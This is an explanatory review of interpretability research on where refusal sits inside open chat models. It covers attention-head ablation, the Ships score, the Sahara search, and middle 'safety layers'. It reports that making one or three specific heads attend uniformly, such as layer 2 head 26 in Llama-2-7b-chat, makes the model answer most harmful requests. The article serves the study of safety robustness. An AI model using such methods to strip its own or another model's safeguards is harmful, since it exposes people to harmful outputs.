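# Attention heads and layers whose removal disables refusal in language models

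## What is refusal, and how do researchers test which part of a model produces it?

In a language model, refusal means declining to answer a request, usually because the request is harmful. For example, when asked for instructions on breaking into a house, Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat replies that it cannot help. Developers add this behaviour after a model has learned to predict text. When anyone can download a model's weights, refusal is the safeguard that comes with them, because the download does not include the filters a company runs around its own service.

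Since 2024, several research groups have reported that refusal in language models depends on small parts of the model, either a few attention heads or a run of middle layers that some researchers call safety layers. If they are right, developers might keep a model safe by protecting those parts, and damage to them might undo the safety training all at once. The strength of the evidence depends on how researchers locate these parts and how they count refusals, and both methods differ from paper to paper.

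### From a prompt to the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-2-7b-chat is a transformer, as are nearly all current language models. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector; each adds its output to it. For the token at position $i$ in layer $l$, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step as

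$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The running sum $x_i$ is the residual stream.

The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 in each of its 32 layers, 1,024 in all. Each head has four matrices of learned numbers. The query matrix $W_q$ and the key matrix $W_k$ together determine how much weight the head gives to each token up to the current one, the value matrix $W_v$ determines what it copies from them, and the output matrix $W_o$ converts the result into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream:

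$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_q x_i)\cdot(W_k x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = W_o \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_v x_j.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax function turns any set of scores into positive weights that sum to one.

Researchers studying refusal look at attention heads because heads can move information between token positions, while an MLP works on one position at a time. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ in one word, asking how to make either a "bomb" or a "model" from everyday items. The language model computes the start of its reply at the last token of the prompt, so heads have to carry information about the word "bomb" to that position.

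After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector $o$ of the last token by one more matrix $W$, which gives a score for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(o\cdot W_v)}{\sum_j \exp(o\cdot W_j)}.$$

The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. Because the residual stream is a sum, each head's contribution is a separate vector that a researcher can delete, scale or replace. Doing so also changes the input to every later layer, so it does not perfectly isolate the head's contribution.

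### Why the first words usually settle it

Developers usually teach models to refuse in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies, including refusals. Preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimisation, then makes the model more likely to give replies that people rate higher. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) summarises the aim for harmful requests as raising the probability of a refusal.

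A model can learn to refuse with very little change. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma model from Google began 96.7% with "I am unable". The researchers then made the base versions, which had received no safety training, begin each reply with a refusal phrase. This reduced the Llama-2 base model's rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Base models have already learned from ordinary writing that a text beginning with an apology rarely goes on to give instructions.

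Qi and colleagues compared the chat models with their base versions token by token on harmful answers and found that the predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. They attribute this to training, because people do not naturally write examples that start to comply and then refuse, and a model that always refuses at once is not penalized for what it would have written later.

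Researchers can often detect refusal from the first token of a reply, which takes little compute. *Ships*, the score Zhou and colleagues use to rank heads, compares next-token probabilities before and after they disable a head, without generating a full reply. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) measures the margin between typical refusal openers and typical compliance openers at the first output token. In the model Qwen2.5-Omni, all 300 refusals opened with "I'm", and none of 180 compliant answers began with "I". But a first-token test can miss refusals that come later. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that the first refusal token typically falls within the first 20 tokens, so a reply may open neutrally and refuse a sentence later. The first token also doesn't show whether a reply that does not refuse contains anything harmful.

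### Counting refusals and harmful answers

To test for refusal, researchers generate whole replies and score them. They usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. "Attack" covers any intervention, including disabling a head inside the model. The requests come from public lists such as AdvBench (520 requests) and JailbreakBench (100 requests).

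The simplest scorer searches a reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the reply as a refusal if it finds one. The list that Zhou and colleagues used includes "However", "In fact" and "responsible", so a fully harmful answer with "However" in its second paragraph counts as a refusal. They added words to the list after reading the output of the altered models, whose style had changed. Such errors lower the measured attack success rate. A harmless reply that contains no listed phrase raises it, because the scorer counts that reply as a successful attack.

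The alternative to phrase matching is a judge model, a second language model or classifier that labels the reply. Studies in this area commonly use Meta's Llama Guard. Arditi and colleagues report both a refusal score from phrase matching and a safety score from Llama Guard 2, because a phrase list cannot show whether a reply is coherent or harmful.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, give an example in which the two differ. A model asked for fake news writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that it is false. Phrase matching finds no refusal and records a successful attack. A safety classifier's verdict depends on whether its categories include misinformation, and a human reader may judge the headline harmless. To measure such disagreements, the researchers applied eight scorers to the same 1,040 replies, which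 two Llama chat models had given to AdvBench requests under an automated attack. One of the researchers had labelled 48 of the replies as real successes. The results for four of the scorers follow.

| Scorer | What it checks | Successes it missed | Replies it wrongly added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | Does the reply contain a refusal phrase? | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Is the text itself unsafe? | 3 | 20 |
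| HarmBench classifier | Is the reply a clear instance of the requested behaviour? | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Does the reply, read alone, match a harm category? | 35 | 45 |

The measured rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, compared with human figures of 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models. "Wrongly" in the table is based on a single annotator's criterion, so the differences between scorers are more reliable than the error figure for any one scorer. The scores also differ when an intervention removes most refusals. Every scorer gave a much higher success rate when Wan and colleagues disabled refusal inside the model than under the automated attack, but on Llama-3 the gap was 58.1 points by one scorer and 91.0 by another. A gap that large is real whichever scorer a paper uses, but a twenty-point difference between two papers may come from the scorers alone.

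The reliability of model judges is disputed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit against more than 6,000 human labels, found that judges often do little better than chance on replies produced under attack, and that judge errors account for much of the reported success of some attacks. The audit understates judges' accuracy in everyday use, because people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excludes the easy refusals. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that human and model judges agreed on whether an answer was acceptable in 97% of tasks but disagreed on whether it was a refusal in 8%. Studies that disable heads mostly use plain requests, so their conditions are closer to those of the second study. But disabling heads also changes the model's writing style, and the audit lists unfamiliar styles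 among the causes of judge error.

Researchers need to count incoherent output separately. When Zhou and colleagues disabled too many heads at once, the models produced nonsensical strings. Gibberish contains no apology, so simple phrase matching would count it as a successful attack, while a judge that looks for harm would probably rate it safe. Neither result is meaningful, because the model is broken. Zhou and colleagues treat highly repetitive or very short output as harmless. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, use three separate scorers: refusal phrases, Llama-Guard-3, and a coherence check that measures how improbable the text is under the original model. Phrase matching and Llama-Guard-3 disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 replies, about one in ten, and in 92% of those cases the reply contained no refusal phrase but Llama-Guard-3 rated it safe. Counting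 every reply without a refusal phrase as harmful would therefore have overstated the damage. The share of gibberish can be small. In a human check in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), both raters found only 4 of 67 flagged replies incoherent, but that figure covers one set of interventions, so other studies still need to check.

### Correlation and intervention

A head that attends strongly to "bomb" in a harmful prompt, but not to "model" in a harmless one where that word takes its place, may help produce the refusal, or it may help the model write about explosives. Harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in subject and vocabulary throughout, so the difference in attention is only correlational evidence. It does not establish that the head affects what the model writes.

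Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in an intact chat model. They then fine-tuned the model on up to a hundred harmful examples, after which it refused almost nothing, and applied the same probe without retraining it. Across six models fine-tuned on the full hundred examples, the probe still ranked harmful above harmless prompts with a probability of 0.750 to 0.995, where 0.5 is chance. Its scores had drifted, however, so its original cut-off often misclassified prompts. Base models that had never had safety training separated the same prompts almost as well as their chat versions, at 0.907 to 0.944 against 0.946 to 0.976. A model's internal activity can therefore mark a request as harmful even when the model goes on to answer it.

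*SafeDepth* (2026) reports the same gap without fine-tuning. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 already registered as dangerous at layer 20 but still led to a harmful answer.

Causal evidence requires an intervention. The simplest is ablation, which disables a component by setting its output to zero, replacing its output with the average over many prompts, or forcing an attention head to weight all earlier tokens equally. Researchers can also rescale a component by multiplying its output by a factor. If refusal disappears when a component is ablated, the component was necessary for refusal, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the term. Because damage to almost any part of a network may disturb it, a convincing ablation includes a matched control. Chu and colleagues disabled the heads and MLP neurons they had identified, then disabled the same number of other heads and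 neurons chosen at random, using ten random draws.

Activation patching is more precise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Zeroing a component disturbs everything it carries, including the fact that the text is English. Patching changes one thing:

1. Run "The Louvre is in" and save the internal activations.
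2. Run the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
3. See whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

If it does, that component carries information about the landmark. For refusal, the two prompts would be a harmful and a harmless request. Copying an activation from the harmful run into the harmless one tests whether it is sufficient to produce a refusal, and copying the harmless activation into the harmful run tests whether the original activation was necessary.

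The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can trigger refusal alone, ablating one changes nothing, so a researcher who ablates heads one at a time will miss both. If refusal needs both heads, ablating either one destroys it, but supplying only one does not restore it. Real models also contain backup heads, which partly compensate when another head is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 0.7 of the lost effect, so ablation exposed only the remaining 0.3. A null result from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a head plays no part. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of metric and of contrasting prompt can also change which components a study identifies.

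### The refusal direction

Much of the later work on heads and layers uses a method from Arditi and colleagues. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model, averaged the residual stream over each set at a given layer and token position, and called the difference, $r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$, the refusal direction. In 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, cancelling this direction in the activations reduced refusals and increased unsafe replies on JailbreakBench. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests; Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga. Chu and colleagues project each head's output onto a direction of this kind to measure how strongly the head pushes towards refusal, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tracks how closely a question's activations align with one at each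 layer. However, a single direction simplifies how models refuse. *Minionese* (2026) summarises later work in which families of directions could control refusal, and in which a model's representation of harmfulness was separable from its refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted directions for 11 categories of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, so a head that scores low against one direction may still contribute along another. Steering along any of them nevertheless produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

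## What happens when a single attention head is disabled?

In Llama-2-7b-chat, disabling one of the model's 1,024 attention heads can be enough to make it answer most harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues reported this in an October 2024 paper, which ICLR 2025 selected for an oral presentation. Averaged over three lists of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 0.04 to 0.64. In Vicuna-7b-v1.5, which was fine-tuned from the same base model, it rose from 0.27 to 0.55. Both models date from 2023, so these results may not hold for current models.

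The result also depends on how the researchers disable the head. One method disrupts which tokens the head attends to but still lets it write to the residual stream, and this produced the large effects above. The other reduces the head's output to nearly zero, and it had almost no effect on Llama-2-7b-chat when the researchers chose heads for a whole list of requests.

### Two ways to disable a head

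Zhou and colleagues disable a head by multiplying one of its matrices by a very small number $\epsilon$, such as 0.00001, whereas earlier researchers usually set the head's output to zero. The effect depends on which matrix they shrink.

Suppose they shrink the query matrix $W_q$. The head's score for token $j$, before the softmax turns scores into weights, is $z_j = (W_q x_i)\cdot(W_k x_j)/\sqrt{d}$, so multiplying $W_q$ by $\epsilon$ multiplies every score by $\epsilon$. Shrinking the key matrix $W_k$ does exactly the same, because the score is a product of the two. For a small $\epsilon$, $e^{\epsilon z}$ is close to $1 + \epsilon z$, and the softmax weights become

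$$\frac{e^{\epsilon z_j}}{\sum_k e^{\epsilon z_k}} \approx \frac{1+\epsilon z_j}{N + \epsilon \sum_k z_k} \longrightarrow \frac{1}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to. The scores drop out, and every token gets the same weight. A head at the twentieth token can attend to twenty tokens, so each gets a weight of 5%, whether the token is "bomb" or "the". Zhou and colleagues call this Undifferentiated Attention; a plainer name is uniform-attention ablation.

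If a prompt has three tokens with scores 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3. The weights are therefore about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, and the head attends almost entirely to the first token. Halving the scores ($\epsilon = 0.5$) gives weights of 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ the scores are 0.004, 0.001 and 0, and each token's weight is within a tenth of a percentage point of one third. In attention maps from the real model, part of the original pattern survives at $\epsilon = 0.5$, the weights are close to equal at 0.001, and no difference between them is visible at $10^{-10}$.

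Shrinking the value matrix $W_v$ works differently. This matrix acts outside the softmax, so the weights stay as they were and $\epsilon$ simply multiplies the result:

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,(\epsilon W_v x_j) = \epsilon \sum_j a_{ij} W_v x_j.$$

The head still attends to the right tokens but adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Zhou and colleagues call this method Scaling Contribution and show that it is equivalent to the older practice of scaling the head's output to zero.

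To compare the two, let the value matrix copy a single number from each of the three tokens, say 10, 2 and 0. (A real head copies vectors.)

| State of the head | Weights on the three tokens | What the head adds |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | 9.5 |
| Uniform attention | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 4 |
| Output scaling, $\epsilon = 0.00001$ | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.0001 |

Under uniform attention, the head still writes an output of ordinary size, but the content is an average over the whole prompt. Output scaling had a much milder effect in Llama-2-7b-chat, even though it removes the head's contribution almost completely.

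### Scoring a head from one predicted word

Ablating each of 1,024 heads in turn and generating full replies every time takes a great deal of computing. Zhou and colleagues avoid it with Ships, short for Safety Head ImPortant Score, which needs only the model's prediction of the first word of its reply. For a harmful request $q$ and a head $h$, the score is

$$\mathrm{Ships}(q,h) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, p_{\setminus h}\big) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{p_{\setminus h}(v)}.$$

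Here $p$ is the intact model's probability distribution over the next token, and $p_{\setminus h}$ is the distribution with the head ablated. The quantity on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical.

Suppose the intact model starts its reply with "I", as in "I cannot", with probability 0.9 and with "Sure" with probability 0.1. If ablating one head changes these probabilities to 0.88 and 0.12, the KL divergence is about 0.002. If ablating another head changes them to 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence is about 0.79, so the second head ranks far higher.

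The score measures the size of a change but not its direction. A head would score high if ablating it made the model begin a refusal with "Sorry" instead of "I", or made it produce nonsense. Zhou and colleagues accept this because a model's refusals of different requests look very much alike, and because most heads are redundant, so ablating them changes little. They infer that a large departure from the usual refusal distribution probably means a shift towards compliance. That is a plausible guess, and they could check it because they went on to generate replies with the top-ranked heads ablated.

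The researchers tested ablation on harmful requests from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Malicious Instruct. For each request, they ablated the head with the highest Ships score and had the model generate 128 tokens, both by always taking the most likely next token and by sampling from the five most likely. They then scored the replies with their phrase list. The averages of 0.64 for Llama-2-7b-chat and 0.55 for Vicuna-7b-v1.5 come from this experiment, both under uniform attention. Output scaling had a weaker effect in both models. Because the researchers selected a head separately for each request, these averages do not by themselves show that one head matters for all requests.

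The rise on Vicuna is about half as large, 0.28 against 0.60. Vicuna answered more than a quarter of the harmful requests before the ablation, so its rate had less room to rise, but it still declined nearly half of the requests afterward.

### How much the prompt format matters

Zhou and colleagues gave the models either the bare request or a plain wrapper that labels the request as a query and leaves a space for the answer. The headline figures, including the rise from 0.04 to 0.64, come from the plain wrapper. Chat models expect a different format, with markers around the user's message and often a system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer places before the conversation. Zhou and colleagues did not use that format because they wanted the same format for both models and wanted to avoid markers that a model had learned to associate with safety training.

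They left out the system prompt for a different reason. A model can refuse because of its weights or because of the text in its prompt, and they wanted to measure only the effect of the weights. To show that prompt text alone can cause many refusals, they gave the base models Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B a set of instructions and three example exchanges before each request. The base models then refused almost everything. The highest rate of harmful answers was 0.05, for Llama-3-8B on JailbreakBench.

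People normally run a chat model with its own format, so the researchers repeated the test with Llama-2's official template and the short system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The intact model answered none of the requests on any of the three lists. When they made the safety head's attention uniform, the attack success rate rose from zero to more than 0.3. That is about half the rise in the plain wrapper, but it shows that the effect does not come only from an unfamiliar format.

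In the examples the researchers show, when a longer system prompt explicitly forbade harmful content, the ablated model repeated part of the prompt instead of refusing or answering. They describe this as a crash under conflicting instructions. They chose the examples by hand, so it is unclear how often this happens. The behavior suggests that the ablation can disturb how the model handles instructions in general, as well as whether it refuses.

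### From one request to a whole list

A head that matters for one request may be irrelevant to the next. To find heads that matter across a whole list, Zhou and colleagues define a second version of Ships, which compares the model's internal activity in place of its next-word predictions:

1. Run every harmful request through the intact model, save the residual stream at the final layer, and stack the saved vectors into a matrix $M$.
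2. Factor the matrix by singular value decomposition, $M = U\Sigma V^{T}$. The columns of $U$ are the main patterns in the data, strongest first. Keep the first few, $U_\theta$.
3. Ablate one head, repeat the first two steps, and keep the corresponding columns, $U_{\mathcal{A}}$.
4. Measure the angles between the space that the columns of $U_\theta$ span and the space that the columns of $U_{\mathcal{A}}$ span, and add them up.

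The angles in the last step are called principal angles. Two flat surfaces in a room illustrate them. A floor and a ramp that rises at 30 degrees share one line, the edge where they meet, so one of their principal angles is 0 and the other is 30 degrees. If the ramp lay flat, both would be 0. The spaces inside a language model have more dimensions, but the calculation is the same:

$$\mathrm{Ships}(Q,h) = \sum_{r=1}^{r_{\mathrm{main}}} \phi_r = \sum_{r=1}^{r_{\mathrm{main}}} \cos^{-1}\!\Big(\sigma_r\big(U_\theta^{(r)}, U_{\mathcal{A}}^{(r)}\big)\Big).$$

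Here $Q$ is the list of requests, $\phi_r$ is the $r$-th principal angle, $\sigma_r$ is the singular value that equals its cosine, and $r_{\mathrm{main}}$ is the number of patterns kept. A head scores high if ablating it changes how the model represents harmful requests at its final layer.

The calculation uses no harmless requests, so a high score could mean either that later layers now process harmful requests like harmless ones or that ablating the head disrupted something else, such as grammar or topic. Like the single-request score, it only gives a shortlist of heads, and researchers use the attack success rate to choose among them.

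The shortlist held up on Llama-2-7b-chat. Ablating only the top-ranked head with uniform attention raised the attack success rate by 0.63 on Malicious Instruct and by 0.58 on JailbreakBench. The researchers also applied uniform attention to each of the 1,024 heads separately and measured the attack success rate. Most ablations made a negligible difference. The few heads that mattered were the same on both lists, and head 26 in layer 2 stood out. This sweep is a better control than ablating a handful of randomly chosen heads because it rules out the possibility that uniform attention in just any head would break refusal. The Ships scores followed the same pattern, with a few heads scoring far above the rest.

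Layer 2 is near the input of a 32-layer model, so a head there can hardly produce the words of a refusal directly. A method that looks for heads close to the refusal itself finds different ones. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ranked the heads of the same model by how strongly their output aligned with the refusal direction. Heads from layers 12 and 16 ranked highest. The researchers ablated about 50 heads at a time, whereas Zhou and colleagues had needed to ablate only one.

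### Searching for groups of heads

Heads may also work together, so Zhou and colleagues looked for groups whose joint ablation does more damage than ablating any single head. Llama-2-7b-chat has about 178 million groups of three heads and about nine trillion groups of five, so checking every group is impossible in practice. In their conference slides, they describe the search for the best combination as a problem that can only be solved approximately at this scale.

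Their approximation is a greedy search called Sahara (Safety Attention Head AttRibution Algorithm). It starts with an empty group. In each round, it tests every candidate head in the model by ablating it together with the current group and computing the list-level Ships score. The head that yields the highest score joins the group. To build a group of three, the search tests about 3,000 combinations instead of 178 million. The researchers usually stopped at five heads or fewer.

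A greedy search can miss two heads that back each other up, because neither is likely to be selected by itself. It also never drops a head it has already added.

The attack success rate on Llama-2-7b-chat peaked when three heads were given uniform attention. On Malicious Instruct, the rise over the intact model was 0.63 with one head, 0.68 with two, 0.72 with three, 0.70 with four and 0.66 with five. On JailbreakBench, the corresponding rises were 0.58, 0.65, 0.68, 0.62 and 0.63. Most of the effect comes from the first head, and the next two together add about 0.1. The researchers attribute the decline after three heads to nonsensical output, which their scoring counts as harmless, so the decline does not mean that the model recovers its ability to refuse.

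Zhou and colleagues compare this result with three earlier methods for finding the parameters behind refusal, all on Llama-2-7b-chat. Removing selected low-rank parts of the weight matrices changed about 5% of the parameters and reached an attack success rate of 0.73. Modifying individual neurons changed about 5% and reached 0.64, and pruning whole layers changed about 3% and reached 0.58. Disabling three heads, about 0.018% of the parameters, reached 0.72. Zhou and colleagues describe the gain in precision as three orders of magnitude, but their figures give a factor of roughly 170 to 280.

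The 0.018% figure counts only the parameters that the researchers edited. Uniform attention edits just one of a head's four matrices, but that edit changes everything the head contributes, and three heads are about 0.3% of the heads in the model. The figure therefore shows that refusal is easy to break with a small edit, not that the computation behind refusal takes place in 0.018% of the model.

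Sahara is also fast. The researchers report that it takes 6 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, compared with about 850 hours for methods that generate a full reply of up to 128 tokens for each head. They extrapolated the larger figure from partial runs, so it is approximate, but the difference is more than a hundredfold, so Sahara would still be much faster even if the estimate were well off.

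Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), with Zhou among the co-authors, argue in *SafeSeek* that heuristic searches of this kind are often unstable and too computationally demanding, and tend to find separate components without showing how they work together. Their method instead attaches an on–off switch to each head and neuron and trains all the switches at once by gradient descent, with a penalty that favours small sets. They tested it on two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The set it found contained 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons, and removing it raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 96.9% while the model kept 92.1% of its general capability. In a model with about a thousand heads, 3.03% is about thirty heads, plus the neurons, compared with Zhou and colleagues' three heads. The difference may come partly from the search method and partly from the models.

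### Replies that begin to comply

A model can avoid a harmful answer by refusing at the first word, or by starting to comply and then turning back with a phrase such as "however", which researchers call course correction. Zhou and colleagues tested whether their ablations also weaken course correction. They forced Llama-2-7b-chat to begin each reply with "Sure, here is" and measured how often it went on to give a harmful answer.

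| Condition | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | Malicious Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced opening, intact model | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Forced opening, uniform attention | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Forced opening, output scaling | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Uniform attention alone | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Output scaling alone | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

After the forced opening, the intact model still avoided a harmful answer in more than half of the cases, but under uniform attention it did so in only a quarter to a third. The ablation therefore affects more than the choice of the first word. Output scaling made little difference either, adding about 0.05 to the effect of the forced opening.

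Because the phrase list includes "However", it catches real corrections here that a list of apologies would miss. It also excludes any harmful reply containing that word from the count of harmful answers, so the true rates may be higher than those in the table.

### The cost to helpfulness

Zhou and colleagues tested whether ablating safety heads also damages the general abilities of Llama-2-7b-chat, which would make the loss of refusal unremarkable. They gave the model five standard tasks without worked examples: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), WinoGrande (which of two nouns a sentence refers to), and ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA (multiple-choice science questions). Ablating the heads lowered the scores only slightly.

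To judge how much the slight drop in scores mattered, the researchers compared the ablated model with copies of the same model pruned by SparseGPT and Wanda, two methods that shrink models by deleting weights that seem unimportant. Under uniform attention, the ablated model usually scored higher than the pruned models, and under output scaling it scored about the same. The scores also fell only slightly when the researchers replaced the safety head with the average of all the heads.

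Together with the sweep over all 1,024 heads, these scores make it unlikely that attack success rises merely because the model is broken. They can still miss some damage, because all five tasks ask the model to pick from a few given answers, and a model can do that well and still write poorly at length. The repeated system prompts and the nonsensical strings from larger groups are examples of failures in longer output that the five tasks would miss. The comparison with pruning is also a modest test, since it shows only that the loss is no worse than one engineers already accept.

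### Why silencing the head does so little

The most informative result in the paper is the difference between the two ablations. The table gives the rise in attack success rate over the intact model, averaged over groups of one to five heads. For the "whole list" columns, the researchers used the list-level Ships score to choose one group for all requests. For the "each request" columns, they chose heads separately for every request.

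| Model and list of requests | Uniform attention, whole list | Output scaling, whole list | Uniform attention, each request | Output scaling, each request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat, Malicious Instruct | +0.68 | +0.02 | +0.46 | +0.22 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, JailbreakBench | +0.63 | 0.00 | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5, Malicious Instruct | +0.11 | +0.13 | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5, JailbreakBench | +0.33 | +0.08 | +0.33 | +0.10 |

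In Llama-2-7b-chat, with one group of heads for the whole list, uniform attention removes most refusals and output scaling removes practically none. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that safety heads are feature extractors. They propose that the head picks out the tokens that make a request harmful, and that uniform attention averages these tokens with the rest, so the model fails to detect the harm. Head 26 is close to the input, which fits this account. A later finding in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) fits it too. In 18 pairs of base and chat models, early attention layers did most to expose whether a prompt was harmful, while late MLPs did most to push the model towards refusing.

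The account explains why uniform attention stops the model from refusing, but it leaves the effect of output scaling hard to explain. Output scaling removes everything the head would have written, including any information it extracted. If the model needed that information to refuse, output scaling should also stop it from refusing.

Zhou and colleagues argue that large models contain many redundant parameters, so a head's influence may persist after its removal, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the head is unimportant. The results for heads chosen per request give this some support. Scaling the output of a single head in Llama-2-7b-chat raised attack success by only 0.07 on Malicious Instruct and 0.03 on JailbreakBench, while scaling three heads raised it by 0.32 and 0.41. This is roughly what one would expect if the model had backup heads for this information.

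However, the other heads are intact both when the researchers scale down head 26's output and when they make its attention uniform. If redundancy lets them compensate in the first case, it is unclear why it does not in the second.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, suggest an answer by distinguishing two ways that replacing a component's output can harm a model. Deletion removes information that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that later layers treat the prompt as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Output scaling deletes nearly everything. Uniform attention deletes less, because the average still depends on the prompt, but it writes a vector that the head would not normally produce, and nearly every later layer builds on it. Refusal may fail in Llama-2-7b-chat because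 that vector misleads the later layers, perhaps by making a harmful request resemble an ordinary one. If so, the model does not need head 26 in order to refuse, but a fault in that head can still stop it from refusing.

Zeroing a component can also spoof. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value, which isn't necessarily neutral for the rest of the model. Li and Janson measured this effect in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. For each head and MLP, they searched for the constant output that hurt the model least, so that the remaining loss came as far as possible from deletion alone. For the median component, that loss was only 11.1% of the loss from zeroing. Zeroing a component therefore tends to make it look more important than it is. Output scaling found almost nothing on Llama-2-7b-chat,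 which is more surprising given that the method usually exaggerates a component's importance.

The whole-list columns of the table probably compare different heads as well as different ways of disabling them, because the researchers ranked heads separately for each ablation method and the two top-ten lists for Llama-2-7b-chat barely overlapped. The list from uniform attention was also more stable from one set of requests to another. The near-zero figures for output scaling may therefore be partly due to its ranking picking the wrong heads.

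Activation patching could distinguish between the two explanations. A researcher could copy head 26's output from a harmless run into a harmful one. The later layers would lose the information about harm without receiving an unfamiliar vector, because the head produces that output on an ordinary prompt. If the model stopped refusing, this would give considerable support to the feature-extractor account, whereas continued refusal would make the damage from uniform attention look more like spoofing.

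With heads chosen for each request, uniform attention on one head of Llama-2-7b-chat raised the attack success rate on Malicious Instruct by 0.66, while two heads raised it by only 0.28 and five by 0.56. The researchers noticed that attack success did not rise steadily with the number of heads when they used the plain wrapper, and suspect that parts of the model that respond to the prompt format are responsible. On Vicuna, the two ablations had nearly the same effect on one of the two lists, Malicious Instruct, where output scaling did slightly more than uniform attention (0.13 against 0.11). The researchers conclude that the role of these heads goes back largely to pre-training, because the top-ranked heads of the two models overlap and Llama-2-7b-chat kept most of its refusals when given the base model's attention weights. The Vicuna result does not fit this conclusion, since one would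 expect the two ablations to differ about as much in Vicuna as they do in Llama-2-7b-chat.

Some researchers have tested other models by zeroing heads, which is the weaker of the two ablations. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), for example, reports that zeroing each of the 336 heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B one at a time left its refusals unchanged. That agrees with the output-scaling result for Llama-2-7b-chat, but it doesn't show whether uniform attention in one of the Qwen heads would have had a larger effect.

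## How were the middle "safety layers" found, and can the finding be repeated?

The head with the largest effect in Zhou and colleagues' sweep of Llama-2-7b-chat was head 26 in layer 2, close to the model's input. At about the same time, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) studied the same model but looked for whole layers instead of single heads. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, they reported that layers 6 to 14 do most to help the model recognise harmful requests, and that three other chat models have a similar run of consecutive layers. They call these runs safety layers. The paper came out in August 2024 and appeared at ICLR in 2025.

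Li, Yao and colleagues first compared the model's internal vectors for harmful and ordinary prompts to find roughly where the model starts to treat them differently. They then strengthened a band of layers around that point and moved its edges until the model refused as many questions as possible. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated both steps in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* The vector comparison showed the same pattern on ten sets of harmful questions, but they could not reproduce the refusal counts, and the edges of the band moved when they changed the questions. There is therefore much stronger evidence that chat models begin to separate harmful from ordinary prompts in their middle layers than there is for any exact pair of edges.

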